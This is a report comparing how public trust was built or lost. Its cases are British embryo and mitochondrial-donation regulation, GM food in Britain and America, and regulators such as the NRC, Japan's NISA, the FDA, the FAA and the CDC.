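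The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or after the primitive streak appeared if that came sooner. It also set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license and inspect fertility clinics and embryo research. No doctor or embryo researcher may chair it. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of clinic staff, describes creating the HFEA as crucial to passing the Act, because it made scientists answerable to someone outside their profession.

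### What the licensing authority refused

The HFEA soon had to turn down people with sympathetic cases. In 1996 it refused to let a widow, Diane Blood, use sperm that doctors had taken from her dying husband without his written consent. The next year, the Court of Appeal allowed her to seek treatment abroad. In 2002 the HFEA stopped the Whitaker family from selecting an embryo whose tissue would match their sick son's. They went to a clinic in Chicago, and the HFEA relaxed its policy two years later. These refusals made it unpopular at the time, but they showed that it did not simply approve whatever clinics wanted.

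The HFEA has been much more permissive about research. Franklin quotes the political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who note that it has approved stem cells from spare embryos, cloned embryos for research, and embryos made by putting human DNA into animal eggs. They say these caused less uproar in Britain than similar proposals did in Germany or the United States, and suggest that extensive public consultation may be the reason. Franklin describes a bargain in which scientists may do controversial work if they accept close supervision and criminal penalties. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* also credits the limit with building public trust. Few polls from the 1990s can show whether people trusted the HFEA or had stopped thinking about the issue.

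The arrangement has also passed the first two tests of durable legitimacy. It has lasted 36 years under governments of both main parties. In 2002 it emerged that a white couple had had mixed-race twins because a Leeds clinic used the wrong man's sperm. The scandal led to an inquiry into the clinic and the regulator but not to any serious attempt to end licensing. In 2010 the government planned to abolish the HFEA as part of a wider reduction in public bodies, but it dropped the plan after a consultation.

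### Three people's DNA

Mitochondrial donation was the hardest case for this arrangement. Mitochondria are the tiny structures that power a cell, and a child inherits them from its mother. If they are faulty, the child may die young. Doctors can move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child then carries a very small amount of the donor's DNA, which a daughter will pass on to her own children. Many countries forbid genetic changes that future generations will inherit.

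British law did too, unless Parliament voted for an exception. The HFEA first ran a public consultation in 2012, with workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and an online questionnaire, and reported broad support. Critics pointed out that the questionnaire, which anyone could answer, had drawn more opponents than supporters. The HFEA gave more weight to the survey and the workshops. The Church of England and the Catholic Church objected, but in February 2015 MPs approved the technique by 382 to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

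The first licence went to a Newcastle clinic in 2017, and the HFEA still had to approve each patient separately. In July 2025 the clinic's doctors reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins. All were developing normally, although some carried low levels of the faulty mitochondria. The report came ten years after the vote, a long wait for families who might have benefited. Eight young children are too few to show that the technique is safe over a lifetime.

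### The limit begins to bind

In 1990, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for anything close to 14 days. In 2016 two teams, one American and one British, grew embryos almost to the limit and then stopped, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. So for its first 26 years, the 14-day rule did not prevent any experiment that scientists were able to do. Warnock, by then in her nineties, opposed extending the limit. She thought the public needed more time to understand the research, and recalled that her own recommendations had taken six years to become law.

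In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethics, recommended raising the maximum from 14 days to 30. Researchers could then study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes, and how organs begin to form. To go beyond 14 days, they would have to justify a time limit for each project, which the HFEA would write into the licence. The Council says its safeguards reflect the views expressed in a UK-wide public dialogue, which Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) also describes. Participants wanted a clear limit in law, an expectation of public benefit and strong supervision. The 14-day rule remains in force unless Parliament changes it.

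Scientists and ethicists disagreed about the proposal in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. Norah Fogarty of King's College London defended the size of the dialogue's 110-person summit as normal for such an exercise, and said the public supports research into miscarriage and stillbirth. Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, replied that people hear about these benefits from the scientists who stand to gain. She wondered whether the old limit had been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

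MacKellar objected in 2016 that Britain could not go on choosing to "prohibit what is useless and legalise what becomes useful". If Parliament moves the limit as soon as it hinders researchers, people may reasonably conclude that the limit never restrained anyone. But a law that Parliament could never amend would also have ruled out mitochondrial donation. How Parliament decides will probably matter more than the number of days it chooses. A long, open debate that ends in another fixed limit would follow Warnock's method.

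### Tomato purée, then soya

GM food sold well in Britain at first. In February 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway started selling purée made from tomatoes that the British company Zeneca had modified to soften more slowly. The tins were clearly labelled and cost less per gram than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them over three years, and in many shops the GM purée outsold the ordinary kind.

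On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that ten young people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, had offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The human disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. *The origins of the debate*, the opening chapter of a book on the GM dispute, puts BSE first among the government and corporate failures that seem to lie behind the public's mood, and describes officials as preoccupied with regaining trust. The agriculture ministry had both promoted British farming and helped to regulate food, which looked very bad after 1996.

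That autumn American farmers harvested their first large crop of GM soya. Monsanto had altered the plants to survive its weedkiller, so farmers could control weeds more easily and cheaply. Exporters mixed the beans with ordinary soya and refused to separate them. Soya was an ingredient in more than half of the processed food in British shops, and European law did not at first require a label. Shoppers who had chosen to buy GM purée were now eating GM soya without being given a choice, and with no benefit they could notice.

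In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and damaged their immune systems. He had not yet published the experiment. The institute suspended him and did not renew his contract. The Royal Society reviewed the work in 1999 and judged it too flawed to support his conclusions, and most scientists agreed. But after BSE many people were unlikely to trust the authorities, and to them it looked as if the institute had silenced him for raising an alarm.

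Newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food" in February 1999. Within weeks, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco announced that they would remove GM ingredients from their own products, as the frozen food chain Iceland had already done. Large manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé followed in Britain. Sainsbury's and Safeway also stopped selling the purée, although it was labelled and had harmed nobody. Governments across Europe were under similar pressure, and the European Union approved no new GM crop or food between October 1998 and May 2004.

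### GM Nation?

The British government still had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. On the advice of its biotechnology commission, it paid for a national debate called *GM Nation?*, which ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. A science review and an economic study ran alongside it. The organisers held regional events and encouraged people to arrange their own, and there were more than 600 local meetings. Anyone could fill in a questionnaire. They also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and divided them into ten "narrow but deep" groups. Each group met twice, and its members could look into the subject between meetings.

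More than 36,000 people completed the questionnaire. About 86% of them were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food, and more than half never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Friends of the Earth announced in a press release that the debate "rejects GM food and crops".

Opponents of GM crops had much more reason to attend the debate's public meetings than people who did not care. Academics whom the government had appointed as independent evaluators studied the debate from the inside for a year and concluded that it was innovative but exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues put equivalent questions to a representative sample and found that most people had mixed feelings and that those who had filled in the debate's forms were not typical (*Using surveys in public participation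 processes for risk decision-making*, 2005).

That representative survey, which Ipsos carried out that summer, found that 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were neither for nor against. While 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries and 45% saw possible benefits for consumers, 85% thought scientists knew too little about the long-term health effects. The debate had overstated opposition, but the survey also found little enthusiasm.

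The dispute over the small groups was harder to settle. The organisers treated them as a control group and said they showed that the wider public was not "a completely different audience" from the activists. Two critics, Campbell and Townsend, questioned that inference, according to an Open University course on the debate. The organisers then played down the claim and stressed that the groups let them follow how people's views changed. Those views had mostly hardened. As members learned more, they became more worried about the risks, although they also saw more potential in medical uses. The groups had 77 members, enough to show that views can change in this way but too few to show how often they do.

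The debate's official aim was to inform ministers about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views", according to Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*. The questionnaire was badly suited to that because it counted the views of whoever chose to take part. The government had promised to consider lay opinion alongside expert advice, according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*. But it was also waiting for the results of three years of farm trials, which participants could not discuss because they came out after the debate had ended.

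In March 2004 ministers refused to allow GM beet and oilseed rape because the farm trials had shown harm to wildlife. They approved one type of GM maize with conditions, but its owner, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks as uneconomic. Nobody has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since. The public got much of what respondents to the questionnaires had asked for, but it is unclear whether the debate caused this, since ministers gave scientific reasons and the supermarkets had already decided against GM food.

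Most people who chose to respond were hostile in all three cases where the British government asked for opinions: the letters to Warnock, the *GM Nation?* forms and the mitochondrial questionnaire. In the Warnock and mitochondrial cases, officials had other ways of judging opinion, and Parliament made a clear decision afterwards. In the 2003 debate on GM food, the representative survey started only after the debate had finished, when the forms' higher figure for opposition was about to reach the front pages.

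### The opposite pattern in America

Americans accepted GM food with much less controversy. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most GM food would not need a special label. A GM tomato went on sale in 1994, GM soya and maize followed in 1996, and more than nine-tenths of American soya is now GM. But the United States has never settled its argument over embryos. A federal advisory report proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock, but it never became law. Since 1996 Congress has banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but federal law sets no time limit on privately funded work. Fertility clinics must report their success rates to the government, but the country has no equivalent of the HFEA.

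So neither Britain nor the United States is more relaxed about new biology in general. In the United States, the argument about embryos became part of the argument about abortion, which Warnock's committee had worked hard to prevent in Britain.

*Worlds Apart?*, published in *Science* in 1999 by George Gaskell, Martin Bauer and colleagues, examined why GM food had fared so differently in Europe and the United States. It compared press coverage, policy and surveys from Europe in 1996 and the United States in 1997. Europeans did at least as well as Americans on textbook questions about biology, so a lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the difference. They were, however, more likely to hold alarming beliefs, for example that eating a GM fruit could change a person's own genes. Americans had much more trust in their food regulators, which fits the idea that trust leads to acceptance. But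 each continent was surveyed only once, so Americans may also have trusted their regulators partly because they did not object to the food. The European interviews took place months after the BSE announcement, when trust was unusually low.

Vermont offers better evidence on labels, because in July 2016 it became the first American state to require them on GM food. Federal law overrode the rule within a month, but many companies had already printed the labels. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared surveys of Vermonters before and after the labels appeared with national surveys over the same years. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. The labels may have reassured people that nobody was hiding anything, or given them a sense of control. But Vermonters had been unusually hostile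 to GM food, and their views might have moved towards the national average anyway.

### Which explanation holds up?

| Case | Benefit to the user | Choice | Recent food scandal | Fixed limit in law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research, Britain, 1990 | Promised treatments | Patients decide about their embryos | No | Yes | Accepted |
| GM purée, Britain, 1996 | Lower price | Clear label | Yes, a month after launch | No | Sold well, withdrawn in 1999 |
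| GM soya, Britain, 1996 | None visible | No label at first | Yes | No | Rejected |
| GM food, United States, 1996 | None visible | No label | No | No | Accepted |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain, 2015 | A healthy child | Patients choose | No | Yes | Accepted |

Visible benefit explains part of the difference. Couples who wanted a healthy baby knew what embryo research was for, but British shoppers had no reason to want soya that suited American farmers. Yet Americans accepted the same soya without any such reason, and the purée disappeared from British shops even though it was cheaper. Benefit seems to help people accept a technology they are already arguing about, as the 1985 poll suggests, but it matters much less when nobody is arguing.

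BSE made the argument about GM food more bitter, but it was not the only cause of the opposition. The purée went on selling for almost three years after the announcement. Austria had no known case of BSE in 1997, when about 1.2 million people, more than a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food. The scandal did the most damage where people already felt that someone was making decisions about their food without telling them.

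The case for labels is stronger, though less simple than the Vermont study suggests. Europe began requiring labels on GM soya and maize in 1998, and labelled GM food has almost vanished from its shops. Vermonters learned from the labels that they had been eating GM food safely for years. European retailers changed their recipes to avoid the label, so most shoppers never had that experience. Labels probably build acceptance when they come early and on something people want, as with the purée, but after a quarrel has started they mainly lead retailers to remove the labelled ingredients.

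Embryo research had a legal limit and a licensing authority, which GM food lacked, but licensing cannot be sufficient by itself to win public acceptance. GM crops also needed official approval, and expert committees assessed their safety before anyone could plant them in Britain. European governments took the final votes together in Brussels, so British MPs never had to vote for GM soya. The embryo law gave opponents a debate and a vote in Parliament on a known date, and they could try to change the result by the same route. In Scharpf's terms, it had far more input legitimacy. Parliamentary debate is not the only route to acceptance, though, since most people accept medicines regulators' approvals without it.

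Opponents of embryo research could vote, write letters and protest, but opponents of GM food could also refuse to buy it. A few supermarket chains sell most of Britain's groceries, and a GM ingredient saved them very little, so they would have had good reason to drop it if even a third of their customers objected, roughly the proportion that Ipsos found in 2003. A minority could therefore remove GM food from the shops without winning any vote, while a minority at least as committed failed to stop embryo research. Perhaps Britain was never as hostile to GM food or as comfortable with embryo research as the two outcomes suggest. British shoppers still buy meat and milk from animals fed imported GM soya, and the law does not require a GM label on these products.

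The European Union is relaxing its rules for plants altered by newer gene-editing methods, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat plants with a limited number of such edits much like conventionally bred ones. Seed companies would have to label the seed, but shops would not have to label the food. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller, the trait that Monsanto's soya had, would stay under the stricter GM rules. England has had similar rules since November 2025, also without food labels, so shoppers there cannot tell from the packet whether a tomato comes from an edited plant.

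## Why do some regulators keep public confidence while others lose it?

Most patients take an approved medicine without wondering who approved it, but official approval did not keep GM soya in British supermarkets. Four factors help explain why people rely on some regulators and not others: whether the regulator also promotes the industry it oversees, whether it can stop a product, whether anyone investigates failures in public, and who can dismiss its leaders. These factors differ widely across nuclear power, medicines, air travel and public health, and several of them changed after a disaster.

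### One commission to sell reactors and police them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting the technology and keeping it safe, an arrangement called a dual mandate. This seemed reasonable at the time, since hardly anyone outside the AEC understood reactors and there was no industry yet to police. The commissioners were also well protected from dismissal, because the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

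In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave a construction permit to Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers had reported that they could not yet say the reactor would be safe there, and the AEC withheld their report. Labour unions sued and eventually lost in the Supreme Court, but Congress had by then made hearings compulsory and the advisers' reports public. According to Thomas Wellock, the official historian of the agency that replaced the AEC, the industry welcomed the hearings because it expected more information to reassure people (National Academies, *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power*, 2022).

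In the mid-1960s, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) concluded that a melted core in one of the new, larger plants might release radioactivity despite the containment around it. The AEC had to admit that a disaster was possible, though unlikely. Safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, and at hearings in 1972 and 1973 some of the AEC's own researchers said under cross-examination that they doubted its cooling rules. A federal appeals court had also criticized the AEC in 1971 over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, holding that its interpretation of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

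The AEC then publicised figures from a study showing that reactors were much less dangerous than activities people already accepted, such as flying. Critics found problems in its method, and in January 1979 the AEC's successor withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

By then the AEC no longer existed. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke it up, and two new agencies opened the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate administration took over research and promotion. Lost trust was only part of the reason for the split. Congress acted in the year after the Arab oil embargo, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) describes the bill's purpose as more efficient management.

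The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could license or close a plant and had no duty to promote nuclear power, but splitting it from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did little for public confidence at first. The new agency inherited most of the AEC's regulatory staff. Opponents of nuclear power had already given up on federal officials and turned to state governments and referendums, often successfully.

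### After Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, President Carter appointed a panel led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The panel reported that October that the main problem was people's attitudes rather than the equipment. Officials had come to believe that reactors were safe enough, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Without fundamental change, the panel warned, the industry and its regulator would "totally destroy public confidence". The NRC, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission before it, had no mandate to promote nuclear power, but it had still behaved partly like its predecessor.

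The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the President could dismiss. Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power. The Kemeny Commission also urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of 1979 power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit and grade every American plant. They share the results with the companies' chief executives but not with the public, and the industry's insurer charges badly rated plants more.

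The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on companies fearing one another's accidents. Joseph Rees named the standard study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after that fear. But at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO pressed managers in private for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant. INPO then condemned the company's management to its directors, and the chief executive soon left. Private inspection seems to have worked best when a public regulator could shut a plant down.

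American nuclear plants ran at under 60% of capacity around 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, and none has melted down since 1979. Wellock calls this period "earning trust" because the industry relied on good operation instead of publicity. The NRC adopted principles such as independence and openness, but he does not think public hearings did much to build trust. Residents often felt silenced, and the companies resented arguing about engineering with people they considered unqualified. He attributes the trust to the long safety record, though he worked for the NRC.

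### A regulator inside the ministry

Japan kept nuclear promotion and regulation together for much longer. From 2001 its reactor regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also oversaw the agency that promoted nuclear energy.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up an inquiry independent of the government, the first in its history. Investigators interviewed 1,167 people and broadcast nearly all their meetings. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) calls the disaster "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric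 Power Company.

The inquiry found that the regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA told operators that they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification for that advice. It also had not passed on American security measures, adopted after the 2001 terrorist attacks, that might have prevented the accident. Because NISA ignored several requests, the investigators had to use parliament's legal powers to get evidence of the collusion. They called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies had come to control their regulator.

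NISA had also tried to manipulate public consultations. In July 2011 two power companies disclosed that the agency had asked them to recruit supporters for public meetings on plutonium fuel, as Boyd reported in *Japanese Nuclear Agency and Utilities Tried to Manipulate Public Opinion*. Chubu Electric refused to plant prepared questions at a 2007 meeting, but it emailed employees to urge them to attend, which left fewer seats for objectors. An independent panel confirmed at least three such requests, according to a news report circulated by the Society of Environmental Journalists. People who had been reassured by these meetings had reason to feel deceived.

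In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent and can remove them only on limited grounds. Tetsunari Iida, an energy analyst whom Boyd interviewed, had feared that a new body would have "the same people in control" under another name. The law limited staff's return to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

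The new authority has been slow and strict. Only 11 of the 54 reactors Japan had in 2011 are running, and more than 20 are being dismantled. In December 2025 the authority suspended its review of two reactors at Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant after a whistleblower reported that the company had manipulated earthquake data. Outside investigators confirmed that the manipulation had gone on for years, and the company's president and chairperson resigned in September 2026 (Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*). The authority acted on the tip, but it had been reviewing the company's application for about a decade, so the case is only partly a success for its inspectors.

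Public opinion has recovered slowly and incompletely. JAIF, the industry's association, reported that in a yearly national poll 18.3% of respondents wanted nuclear power increased or kept at its level before the accident, while 39.8% wanted to use it for now but gradually abolish it. Nagata (2026), in *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, found that about a third of people answered "don't know" about future use. That was the highest share yet, and it rose markedly among those aged 24 or under. Nagata's organisation, which runs the poll, has promoted nuclear energy since 1969. None of these questions is about the new regulator. Higher fuel prices explained growing acceptance in America, and they are at least as likely as the regulator to explain it in Japan.

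### Medicines and the power to say no

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as an elixir. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied alcohol and the product had none. Inspectors traced almost all of the elixir, prescription by prescription. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, though an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

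That rule gave a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, the chance to stop thalidomide. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it as a sedative. Kelsey kept finding the evidence inadequate, particularly after reports of nerve damage in British patients, and each objection restarted the review period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to malformed limbs in newborns. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, because the company had given the drug to doctors to try on their patients. After newspapers made Kelsey a heroine, a 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and required FDA approval before a drug could be sold.

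Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's authority depends on its reputation as well as on these statutes. Groups such as doctors, companies, members of Congress and foreign regulators believed that the agency had unusual scientific skill and would protect patients. Because of this belief, Congress gave it more power, courts deferred to it, and companies designed their trials as its staff preferred. Carpenter shows that reviewers were judging whether drugs worked before the 1962 law required them to. Protecting the agency's reputation also gave officials a reason to be slow, because a harmful drug on the market causes a public scandal, while the deaths of patients waiting for a good one rarely make the news.

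The FDA's power to keep companies out of the market explains why they file applications, but not why Congress kept extending that power or why other countries copied the agency's methods. Still, a good reputation doesn't guarantee good decisions. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. In 1988, AIDS activists who thought the FDA's caution was killing people besieged its headquarters to demand faster access to treatments.

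The reputation Carpenter describes is also mainly a reputation among professionals. According to Gallup, 44% of Americans rated the FDA's work excellent or good in 2019 and 40% in 2021. By September 2026 the figure was 25%, the lowest Gallup has recorded. People still take the medicines the FDA approves, which this report calls acceptance, and acceptance can outlast trust for some time. The FDA also lacks some features that reformers usually want. The President can dismiss its commissioner at will, and companies have paid for much of its drug reviewing since 1992. For decades, its ability to refuse a drug, and one famous refusal, seem to have mattered more to its standing than those features.

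### Investigators who cannot make rules

When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds out why, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and approves the aircraft. The two bodies have been fully separate since 1975 because Congress reasoned that an investigator has to be free to blame the regulator. The NTSB cannot ground a plane or fine an airline, but it holds public hearings, publishes its evidence and makes recommendations that the FAA must answer. By law its members, like the NRC's commissioners, can be removed early only for misconduct or neglect, though President Trump dismissed one in May 2025.

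Aviation also has a system for reporting near-accidents. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had almost done the same six weeks earlier, but their warning had gone only to colleagues at United. The FAA tried collecting reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In April 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that crews trust the promise of confidentiality.

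Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died worldwide for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, which makes flying about 39 times safer. Much of the improvement came from better engines, cockpit instruments and training, and accident investigators' findings led to many of those changes.

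The FAA also had a dual mandate, because a 1958 law required it to foster civil aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. The dual mandate had not stopped flying from becoming far safer since the 1960s, and ending it did not prevent the FAA's worst failure, which came later.

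### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed.

The FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX under a system that lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the certification work for the government. The FAA has long delegated this work, and some delegation is unavoidable because the agency cannot employ enough engineers to check every part. But Boeing paid those employees and was hurrying to compete with Airbus. The FAA officials who reviewed MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both of the plane's fatal crashes, also did not fully understand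 how powerful it had become. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying. After the second, it grounded them only once China, the European Union and many other countries had done so.

Congressional investigators reported in September 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". A law passed that December gave the FAA direct control over who does the work it delegates and made it illegal for a company to pressure those people.

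The clearest loss of confidence was among other regulators, who had long accepted FAA approvals almost automatically. Europe's agency insisted on its own review and test flights, and China kept the MAX out of service until January 2023. In a December 2020 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said they were unlikely to fly on a MAX, and 45% said they would be unlikely to even after it had been back in service for six months. The planes still filled up again, though few travellers choose a flight by its aircraft type.

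Confidence in flying as a whole was more stable. In January 2024, the month a panel blew out of another MAX in mid-air, 71% of Americans told the pollster AP-NORC that air travel was very or somewhat safe. In February 2025, just after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington and killed 67 people, 64% said so. Americans rated the FAA itself lower. Fewer than 35% rated it positively in September 2025, according to Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025), though a year later 43% did, one of the best results for any federal agency. Asked which industries had regained public trust, Wellock named the airlines and said they had done so only through long stretches without a major accident.

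### Losing confidence without an accident

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises Americans on vaccines and outbreaks. In 2009 it was the best-rated federal agency Gallup asked about. It has since lost more public confidence than any other body in this comparison, and the latest drop followed a change of leadership rather than a technical failure.

| Question | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
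|---|---|---|---|
| CDC doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | 64% (2019), 40% (2021), 40% (2024) | 31% (September) | 26% (September) |
| Trust its health recommendations (Harvard and de Beaumont) | 74% to 78% (2022 to 2024) | 77% (spring) | 50% (March) |
| Trust its vaccine information (KFF) | 63% | 59% (spring) | under half (January), half (July) |
| Favourable opinion (Pew) | | | 47% (October) |

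Public confidence in the CDC first collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the agency made technical mistakes, including faulty early test kits and a reversal on masks. The collapse was also intensely partisan, with positive ratings among Republicans falling from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021 while most Democrats still viewed the agency positively (Adkins, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, 2026).

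Democrats lost confidence in the CDC after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the outside panel that recommends vaccines, saying that a clean sweep was needed to restore public confidence. In August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate had confirmed her. She testified that Kennedy had told her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which he disputed. The health department later shortened the list of routine childhood vaccines.

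The share of Democrats who rated the CDC positively fell from 65% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. Among Republicans it rose from 19% to 32%, still less than half its pre-pandemic level. Party control alone doesn't explain Americans' trust in the agency, because Republican confidence did not fully recover when their own side ran it. Only about 600 people answered the CDC question in Gallup's latest poll, so the party figures are rough, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

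*One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, records the largest single fall in trust, 27 points in a year. In the same survey, 68% of people agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies public opinion at the University of Pennsylvania, cautioned that two political questions came just before the one about trust, which probably made the answers more partisan (Grabenstein, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, 2026). Other pollsters found smaller falls. By the spring of 2025, KFF, a health policy research group, had measured a drop of only four points, with trust falling among Democrats and rising among Republicans (WYDaily, 2025).

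Some of the CDC's loss of trust must be due to general distrust of government. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) describes falling trust in official information about the economy and elections as well as health. Trust in local health departments also fell in the Harvard survey, from 82% to 70%. That drop is less than half the CDC's, so the CDC's own troubles probably account for the rest of its decline.

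Fewer than half of Americans are confident that the CDC, the FDA or the environmental regulator can act without outside interference, according to KFF (2026). Unlike the FDA, the CDC cannot stop a product. It mostly gives advice, which has little influence on a parent who thinks politicians wrote it. Dissatisfaction with the process can therefore hurt the CDC faster than it would hurt a regulator whose approval companies need.

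### A nuclear regulator under orders to hurry

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, rewrite its rules and reconsider its radiation limits. The order also set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Three weeks later he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of the grounds required by the 1974 law that created the commission. A separate order had already put the rules of independent agencies under White House review.

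Supporters of the order blame the NRC for the industry's decline. The order states that between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. It accuses the agency of guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the drawbacks of having fewer reactors. Those drawbacks can include deaths. At the National Academies workshop, the historian Spencer Weart cited an estimate that burning more fossil fuel after the Fukushima shutdowns had caused some 30,000 premature deaths. Congress had already accepted part of the criticism in a 2024 law, passed with support from both parties, that told the NRC to license efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily.

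Critics reply that reactors went unbuilt for financial reasons. Since 2012 the NRC has licensed 14 large new reactors, and companies have finished two. Wellock also says that most plants fail for economic reasons. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, warns that a regulator without independence from politics and industry risks an accident. A growth target, deadlines and commissioners without job security come close to restoring the AEC's dual mandate, although the NRC still has no legal duty to promote the industry.

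The criticism of the dismissal is stronger than the criticism of the deadlines. A regulator can be quick and independent, and slowness alone does not make a reactor safer. But if the President can remove a commissioner without explanation, the public has less reason to believe that an approval reflects the engineers' judgement. So far the order has had no visible effect on opinion. A year after it, respondents to Bisconti's survey still ranked the NRC near the top for accurate information, though few had probably heard of the change.

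### What the arrangements can and cannot explain

| Body | Also promotes the industry? | Can stop a product? | Investigates failures in public? | Who can dismiss its leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1954 to 1975 | Yes | Yes | Only under pressure from courts and hearings | President, for cause |
| NRC, since 1975 | No, but under a growth target since 2025 | Yes | Yes, and a presidential inquiry did in 1979 | President, for cause (ignored in 2025) |
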